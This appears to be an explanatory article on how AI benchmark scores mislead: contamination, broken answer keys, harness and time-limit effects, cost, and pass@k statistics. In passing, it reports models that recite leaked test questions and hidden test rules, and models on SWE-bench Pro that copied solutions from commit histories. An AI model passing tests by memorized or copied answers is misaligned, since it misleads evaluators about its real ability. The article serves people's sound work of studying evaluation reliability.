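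OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, but the published evidence supports a weaker claim. OpenAI gives striking examples but doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled or what each would have scored without memory. If memory explained all 31 near-impossible passes, it would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. The true figure could be lower, since some passes may have been good guesses, or higher, since memory may have helped on other tasks too. Even a few points are enough to make comparisons unreliable between models that are a point or two apart.

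OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, while admitting that it isn't perfect. When OpenAI questioned models about it in the same way, it found fewer and milder cases of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

A newer model shows similar signs on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench, whose tasks also have tests that the model can't see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran an earlier study of this benchmark. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules while working that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro for its instructions, it stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for Kimi K3.

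A model judge counted the matches, and some of them could come from general knowledge. In one task, Kimi listed the vocal ranges that the tests required for a harmony in the style of Bach, and textbooks give similar ranges. The earlier study has stronger evidence. It changed a task to contradict one of the unseen rules, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

### How many points is a leak worth?

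*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tries to estimate how much of a base model's overall score is memory. The paper gave four recent models ordinary few-shot prompts from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to write the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from the programming test HumanEval. The paper counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with any options and the reference answer. The Anti-Hack score is the model's score with every leaked question marked wrong.

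| Base model | Average score | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the Anti-Hack score assumes that a model would have failed every question it can recite, so it is a floor and not an estimate of ability. The published figures allow a fairer check. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of questions that ERNIE did not recite gives its accuracy on those questions alone:

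| Benchmark | Score | Share recited | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 85.4% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 80.1% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it couldn't recite. If it had scored 86% on all of GSM8K, its score would have dropped by about 5 points, not 74. This check isn't conclusive either, because ERNIE may have trained on the other questions without being able to recite them. But a model that can recite most of a test may still have been able to pass without having memorized it. Reproducing a test sentence also doesn't always mean that the test leaked into the training data. On WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ by one word, all four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of the test, probably because seeing one sentence of a pair is enough to guess the other.

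In controlled experiments, researchers know how much of the test leaked because they put it in the training data themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Even one copy made the models noticeably better at predicting the test's text, but with up to ten copies, their scores stayed close to those of models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. They fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had learned only the text.

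Training on more fresh data weakened the effect, and long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones. Sampling at temperature 1 instead of 0 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve hardly any of these problems without having seen them. A stronger model might learn some mathematics from the leaked problems.

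In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested larger models on 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offers four plausible values, and nothing in it reveals which is right. For each model and programming language, Singh trained one copy of the model on the missing facts for half of the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, then compared the two copies on the same tasks. The copies scored 25% without the facts, the same as guessing, and between 3.2 and 10.7 points higher with them, depending on the model and language. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gains, so a steady score on paraphrased questions can't rule out memory.

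LeakScale's tasks are an extreme version of the `edit_only` problem, because even a highly skilled model can't work out the missing fact. This makes the measurement clean, but it doesn't show how much a leak helps when a model could have worked out the answer.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of training on paraphrased test items at a rate they estimate is natural, four paraphrases per item in every 10,000 training examples. They paraphrased half of the reasoning benchmark MuSR, mixed the results into ordinary training data, and tested three models on the other half. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the paraphrases. They had learned something about MuSR's kind of puzzle, though the researchers found little sign that it helped elsewhere. The setup made an effect fairly easy to find, because the paraphrases made up 5% of the training examples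 and the models went through them up to ten times.

The effect varied between benchmarks. In separate experiments with larger doses, paraphrases hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and one version lowered the score by more than 8 points. Paraphrases of MBPP raised accuracy by about 7 points on problems whose paraphrases the model had not seen. They also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program than like memory.

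Even training on exact copies of a test doesn't always raise the score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six benchmarks to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's average score was 10.8 points higher than that of a model fine-tuned on a similar amount of clean data. The score went from 21.7% to 40.0% on the 2025 AIME but stayed at 77.5% on another contest, AMC 2023. A model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples beat both, averaging 61.2% against 53.3% for the contaminated model.

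*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also replicates an earlier finding that models can forget contaminated questions as training continues. A significant advantage remained for questions that the researchers had repeated 144 times. In these experiments, contamination raised scores by anywhere from nothing to more than 18 points, so there is no standard amount to subtract from a contaminated score.

### The random-reward puzzle

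In 2025, contamination became the leading suspected cause of a strange training result. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally rewards solutions that reach the right final answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, assigned rewards at random instead, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

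Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had some way to answer. Researchers disagree about what it was.

Shao and colleagues point to Qwen models' habit of reasoning in computer code, which tends to accompany right answers. In their training method, an update can raise a token's probability by no more than a set percentage of its current value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.50 can rise by 0.10, but a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. This may favor whatever the model already does often. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code reasoning rose from about 65% to more than 90%.

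Wu and colleagues blame contamination, citing Qwen's ability to complete MATH-500 problems from their openings. They generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards brought steady improvement. But long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics, so random rewards could have failed there for another reason. Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain came from format. The original model scored much lower with a chat template than without one, and training recovered most of the difference. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memory in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo.

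A third explanation is that random rewards help any model that is already good at the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the limit on updates has too small an effect to teach anything. They obtained similar gains with a strong version of Llama, but they acknowledge that the models behind it also show contamination on MATH-500, so contamination could explain those gains. A smaller Qwen model that may have been contaminated did not improve, which suggests that contamination is not enough by itself. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) provides better evidence that contamination isn't necessary, reporting such effects on clean tasks that a model already does well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly argues that random rewards can bring out useful behavior that the starting model can already produce.

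*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the cause of the result an open question because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. In the 2026 lecture, Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, therefore goes too far in saying that only contamination can explain it. The review adds that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. Whichever explanation is right, a higher score on MATH-500 doesn't show that a training method has taught a Qwen model any mathematics. To support that claim, researchers need to compare their method with random rewards and repeat the test on newer problems and other models.

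### Private and renewed tests

A private test keeps its questions off the web, so developers are much less likely to train on them. SWE-bench only hides its tests during a task, which is no protection if the answers are public elsewhere. OpenAI now favors benchmarks such as GDPval, for which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. The company acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

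Keeping a benchmark private prevents outsiders from checking its questions. Anyone can look up the `get_annotation` task and see that its test is unfair, but a private benchmark could contain many such tasks without the public knowing. Readers have to trust whoever runs it, unless the owner lets an independent group inspect the questions. The benchmark also becomes less private with use, because testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer. The owner then needs the developer to promise not to keep them.

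Some tests, such as LiveBench, publish their questions but keep adding new ones. This lets outsiders check the old questions while models face some they can't have seen. But it takes continual work, and the changing questions make progress hard to track. If the best score rises from 60% to 70% between two editions, the models may have improved or the questions may have become easier. The organizers can tell only by running older models on the new edition, which costs money and becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model.

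Zhang, Klyman and colleagues want developers to publish overlap figures, or their training data, with any score on a public test. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a model gains 10 points on one and nothing on the other, the gain may be specific to the first test. Both proposals would keep the test questions public, but outsiders still could not repeat the search behind a closed developer's overlap figures.

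## Are the test questions and their graders right?

Even if a model has never seen a test, its score can be wrong because of errors in the answer key or the grading software. For example, Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that on one benchmark, where the key was "$5", the software marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. A language model used as the grader would probably accept all three, but it has biases of its own.

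A grader can also accept a wrong answer. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has tasks where the right outcome is to leave the company's records alone, so an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, estimates that weak checks of this kind inflated measured performance by 38%. According to the same paper, changes to some websites broke the checks in OSWorld, a test of whether a model can operate a computer, and this lowered measured performance on its Chrome browser tasks by 28%.

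Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and five of them have faulty answer keys that reject every correct answer. A model that can solve 80 of the tasks, including four of those five, loses four points and scores 76. If those five tasks instead have tests so weak that any answer passes, the model gains only one point, for the one task of the five it can't solve.

| Share of tasks the model can really do | Score with five impossible tasks | Failures that are the key's fault | Score with five free passes |
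|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 | 2 of 62 | 43 |
| 80% | 76 | 4 of 24 | 81 |
| 100% | 95 | 5 of 5 | 100 |

The weakest model fails 62 tasks, only two of them because of faulty keys, while the perfect model fails five, all because of faulty keys. Errors therefore matter most near saturation, when scores are so close to the ceiling that a benchmark no longer separates models. The ceiling on the test with impossible tasks is 95. A model that scored 97 must have matched a wrong key on at least two tasks, which makes that score more suspicious than a 95.

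### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified and told developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built by the data company Scale AI. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

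OpenAI began with an automated filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and some models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents went through each task several times, running the tests, reading the surrounding code and studying how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced software engineers formed an opinion of each task before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

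The defects were mainly of four types:

| Defect | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand details that the instructions don't mention | Rejects correct work |
| Underspecified prompt | The instructions leave out a requirement that the model can't reasonably infer | Rejects correct work |
| Misleading prompt | The instructions point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests | Rejects correct work |
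| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | Accepts incomplete work |

Verdent's *What is SWE-Bench Pro*, a software vendor's guide, describes a task whose instructions contradict its hidden test. The instructions ask for a single leading space when converting text to the Markdown format, but the test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, including at least 56 that the agents considered broken, or at least 105 that the engineers did.

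Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. The agents found this defect in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and it was the engineers' most common label for 9.4%, or about 69. Even a model that passed all the tasks with this defect must have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

Those other tasks must have been unfair but not impossible. A model may guess the missing detail, work it out from similar code nearby, or remember it, as GPT-5.2 apparently remembered `edit_only`. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

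The 80.3% score is therefore very hard to interpret. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are sound and 200 are broken. The model could have passed anywhere from 73% of the sound tasks (387), if it passed all the broken ones, to 100%, if it passed only 56 of the broken ones.

OpenAI has an interest in the result because its own models compete on the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the company announced the audit along with its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly. According to Verdent, Scale's published method has human experts clarify underspecified problem reports, so Scale had at least anticipated that problem.

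OpenAI blames the problems on how the tasks originate. Programmers on open-source projects often settle what a change should do over a long discussion, then write tests to check that particular change. Neither the issue report nor the tests were meant for someone who missed the discussion. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### FrontierMath before and after its corrections

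Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath to test models, and other experts vetted them, but many still contained errors. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, keeps nearly all of the problems private. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an early round of repairs in January 2026, when the organization found faults affecting two of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. Each problem is worth about two points. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the old answers and found that five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other fault was in the wording of the problem, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI corrected the problem and reran it on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two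 solved it.

The full audit found far more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

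Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on the day of the release that scores rose for all models, while the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% and 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

Those figures show a gain of 37 points on Tiers 1–3 and 50 on Tier 4, but part of each gain comes from the corrections. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If no model could have passed any of these, the highest possible score was about 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% means that it solved about 87% of the sound problems, which would match Fable 5. The same calculation for Tier 4, where 19 of 50 problems had errors, gives GPT-5.4 Pro about 61%, still well below Fable 5's 88%. The assumption is extreme, because models may have passed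 some of the faulty problems. The corrections could therefore account for anything up to the whole gain on Tiers 1–3, but probably not the whole gain on Tier 4. Measuring their effect would require GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the corrected version.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that experts wrote across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. One question concerns speculative decoding, a way of making a language model write faster. A small draft model proposes each token, and a larger target model accepts it with probability

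min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to that token. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The two probabilities are then equal, their ratio is 1, and the model accepts every token. The official answer was "less than 1".

The question's writer had reasoned that a graphics chip may calculate the two probabilities slightly differently, so that they don't quite match. That can happen on real hardware, but it isn't a property of the method. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected the answer to exactly 1, but until then a model that answered 1 was marked wrong.

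Other questions have more than one defensible answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question about metal fatigue that requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer is based on 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit. The paper's reviewers looked closely at 99 physics questions and found 16 with official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

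Estimates for other subjects vary with the method. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The benchmark's makers then did their own check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate is 25% when one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. Differences in such rules may account for much of the gap between 18% and 29%.

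Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the total, but not all of them had wrong official answers. Some revisions changed only an answer's explanation, which graders don't use, and the reviewers lacked the expertise to judge many of the uncertain questions.

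Their results allow a better estimate of how many errors affected scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed and 9.95 points on the full set of text-only questions. If the gain came entirely from the changed questions, they make up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives about 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

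The seven models stayed in the same order on the full set after the corrections, except that two were no longer tied. But Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. So the errors affected some models' scores more than others, and they could have decided the order if the scores had been closer.

Removing the questions that models can already answer makes a benchmark harder, but it can also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Phan and colleagues screened questions this way, using the leading models of the time. A question with a wrong key tends to pass the screening, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The screening removes 760 sound questions and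 keeps 190, along with all 50 faulty ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 21%. Reviewers would have to check the answers thoroughly to lower it again, but according to The Decoder, Phan and colleagues' reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

### Using models to check the tests

Strong models have made it practical to audit a whole benchmark. An agent can run the tests and read the code for hundreds of tasks, several times each, which would take engineers months. Zhai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each question eight times and compared the results with the official answer. When models repeatedly reach the same answer and it differs from the official one, an expert has good reason to review the question.

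An auditing model may share the tested models' mistakes. Models learn from much the same text, so a misconception that is common online may be common to all of them. If whoever wrote the question had the same misconception, the models will agree with the wrong answer key and the audit will miss the error. If the writer knew better, the models will flag a correct key, and a careless reviewer may change it to the models' answer. Scores would then rise, just as they do when a wrong key is corrected. The large gains that Zhai and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence that their corrections are right. Their procedure is better evidence. Two teams of experts proposed repairs independently, and other experts made the final choice.

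An audit can also introduce a bias if it starts from the tasks that models fail. Suppose a 100-task benchmark has five tasks that are impossible to pass and five that pass any answer. A model that can do 80% of tasks should score 80, but it scores 77. An auditor who studies only the failures will repair the impossible tasks but miss the ones that pass any answer. The score then rises from 77, which was three points too low, to 81, which is one point too high.

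OpenAI's filter examined more than failures, but its results suggest that models have trouble detecting tests that are too lenient. The agents found 80% as many broken tasks as the engineers overall, but less than half as many tasks with low-coverage tests. OpenAI describes the agents' labels as conservative.

Both of OpenAI's reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so they can't show how many defects it missed among the other 445. Engineers could estimate this by reviewing a random sample of those tasks. If they found six broken tasks in a sample of 100, for example, there would be about 27 among the 445. FrontierMath gives some reason to expect missed defects. Its first AI-assisted count was about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%, though the review may still have been under way when Epoch AI announced the first count.

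## How much of a score comes from the test setup and from chance?

Two teams can give the same model the same sound questions and still publish different scores. They may have set up the test differently, or one of them may have been lucky. Setup matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. An agent's score depends on:

- the harness, including what it lets the model remember from one step to the next
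- the tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code
- the time limit
- the token budget, which is how much text the model may write, including its reasoning
- the serving software, which runs the model and passes on its output
- the hardware

Somebody has to choose each of these, and according to Lambert most of the choices go undocumented.

### The same games in different harnesses

Some of the largest measured effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and acts with a few keys or a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could solve every game, while leading models scored below 1%.

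The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, it earns roughly

(actions a typical person needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a harness that helps a model reason between moves can raise its score.

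The official harness gives models a short prompt telling them to win the game, and no tools. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% this way at launch. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build better harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the builders hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one known as the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways.

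ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the games well enough, which the 97.1% clearly supports. Its other conclusion, that the benefit of a hand-built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games, is less certain because TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had built for. The harness seems to have worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. Lambert cites only the game where it worked, which makes harnesses look more reliably helpful than they were.

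OpenAI later greatly raised its scores by enabling two settings that contain no knowledge of the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official test. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

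OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarizes old history instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues went much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In their harness, Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan.

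| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, old history summarized | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The Schema figure is partly due to luck. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. This biases the score upward, as choosing the best of several versions does on Arena, but it could hardly account for a gap of 57 points.

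### Does the harness reveal ability or supply it?

ARC Prize objects to specialized harnesses because people can put their own intelligence into them. To show this, it released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. A harness can also contain subtler help, such as a strategy that suits this kind of game or a well-chosen set of tools. ARC Prize wants to know how a model handles a problem nobody has prepared it for, and it argues that a future general intelligence won't need such help from a harness. The Decoder reports that the official scores use a standardized approach without provider-specific settings.

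OpenAI argues that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, which doesn't happen in normal use. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a long task, and ChatGPT and Codex run them that way. Lambert similarly argues that leading models in general score lower outside the harness their developers trained them in. Like the model, the human testers had no tools, but they could remember their plans from one move to the next.

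OpenAI has the better case on retained reasoning and compaction, because these settings contain nothing about the games and would be equally available for writing a contract or repairing a program. If a model wins with them, its own reasoning must have found the solution. Schema is harder to classify because it includes no solutions but does tell the model to turn an unknown game into a program, which is good human advice about how to play. The replay harness shows only that people can win. Interpreting a score from a custom harness therefore requires knowing what its builders knew about the test and how much of that they put in.

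ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and summarizes long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results of the year's competition, gives these scores for two recent models:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
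| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%, almost 11 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness, has GPT-6.2 ahead by 100.00% to 97.72%. Fable's score there is so far above 81.2% that it evidently comes from the Provider Adapter. Testing both models on the same harness doesn't settle which is better, for much the same reason that using the same prompt format doesn't. The Standard harness favors models that write themselves good notes, which is only one of the skills the games were meant to test.

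Comparing scores from different harnesses is even worse. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, many news reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects TNW's own coverage among others, points out that the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. The gain over Sol is still very large for two months, but it is 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines.

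### Time limits, servers and chips

When a test has a time limit, the score depends partly on how fast the model runs. Suppose a model needs to write 60,000 tokens to finish a task. This takes 10 minutes on a server that produces 100 tokens a second and 20 minutes on one that produces 50. With a 15-minute limit, the same model passes on the faster server and fails on the slower one. Lambert cites reruns of Terminal-Bench 2 in which limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points, a gain many developers would be pleased to get from a new model.

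A model that reasons at length can score lower on Terminal-Bench than a faster one when the time limit is short, and higher when it is long, so a score means little unless you know the limit. A long limit isn't necessarily the right one, because someone who needs a fault fixed within ten minutes has no use for a repair that takes an hour.

ARC-AGI-3 limits actions instead. Because a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because finishing the level after that point would earn at most (1/5)², or 4%. But this calculation covers only the level in progress. A model that would have understood the game after the cutoff also loses its chance at the later levels, which count for more.

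Faults in serving software can make a good model look bad. Lambert gives the example of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. A tool call is a message in a set format that the software has to read and carry out. Because of three bugs in vLLM, fewer than 20% of Kimi K2's tool calls succeeded. Fixing the bugs raised the success rate to 99.9% with the same model weights. These are rates for single tool calls, not benchmark scores, but an agent may make dozens of calls in one task. If a much milder fault broke one call in 20, only about 60% of ten-call tasks would have no failed calls (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The model might recover by trying again, but that would take more time and tokens.

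The effect of hardware is harder to measure. Lambert reports that results vary with the type of chip, how many requests the server handles at once, and how it divides the model between chips. Small numerical differences can change the course of a long piece of reasoning. In a large test that runs many tasks in parallel, one faulty machine can also stall the rest.

Limited hardware can force changes to the model itself. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, for a competition that allowed one graphics card and nine hours on ARC-AGI-3. To fit the model on the card, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits per number, then trained the smaller model to imitate the original. The agents saved confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files they could consult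 later. The system reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many complementary choices rather than any single one. That score measures the whole system, of which the Qwen model was only one part.

### What did the score cost?

Most leading models now have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they reply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six settings:

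| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the effort setting. On the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference, and Astra with effort set to none scored 34 points above its best Standard result. The widely quoted scores of 62.7% on Standard and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter used different settings, maximum effort for the first and high effort for the second. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter score is 98.6%.

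More effort usually cost less here, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves, and every move costs money. That isn't a general rule. Lambert thinks that spending more tokens normally raises a score, and that published comparisons seldom use the same number of tokens. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports results for o3 on an older set of puzzles with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing power. A single percentage for o3 would not have shown which setup produced it.

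Cost can change which model is the sensible choice. Suppose model A completes 60% of a company's tasks at $2 an attempt, and model B completes 70% at $10. The company could run A three times on every task for $6. At least one attempt would succeed on 94% of tasks (1 − 0.4³) if the attempts were independent, but a model tends to fail on the same hard tasks repeatedly, so the company would have to measure how much the extra attempts help.

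### Several attempts at one problem

The usual measure of this benefit is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts solves the problem. A tester could simply make *k* attempts and see whether any passed, but that yields only a yes or a no for each problem and changes a lot from run to run. Lambert recommends a method from the 2021 paper on Codex, an OpenAI programming model. The tester makes a larger number of attempts, *n*, counts the number that pass, *c*, and calculates

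pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then takes the average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain nothing but failures.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and three pass. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

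Calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ from the 30% success rate, which gives 83%, produces estimates that are too low on average. The formula with groups is unbiased because any five attempts chosen in advance are five independent tries by the same model, so the chance that they all fail is the quantity the tester wants to know. Averaging over all 252 groups makes the estimate steadier without shifting it. More attempts also make it steadier, and the Codex paper used 200 to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100.

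When *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the ordinary accuracy averaged over the attempts. Even pass@1 depends on the sampling settings. A higher temperature makes a model's replies more varied, which can lower pass@1 and raise pass@100.

Majority voting also uses several attempts but submits only the most common answer. Suppose three of ten replies to the school math problem about Natalia's clips give the correct answer, 72. If no wrong answer appears more than twice, 72 is submitted and the model gets the point. If four of the other seven replies stop at 24, the number of clips sold in May, 24 is submitted and the model gets no point. Pass@5 is 92% in both cases because it depends only on how many replies are correct.

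Voting among a model's attempts doesn't require knowing the right answer. Pass@k, however, describes what a user would get only if something can pick out the right attempt, such as a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs. Without such a check, pass@k can greatly overstate a model's ability. For example, a model that guesses at random on a four-option test has a pass@10 of 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

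### How far can luck move a score?

The standard error measures how much a score would typically differ with another selection of questions. Give each question a result of 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *p* be its chance of being right on a question picked at random. The average result is *p*, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from *p*, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

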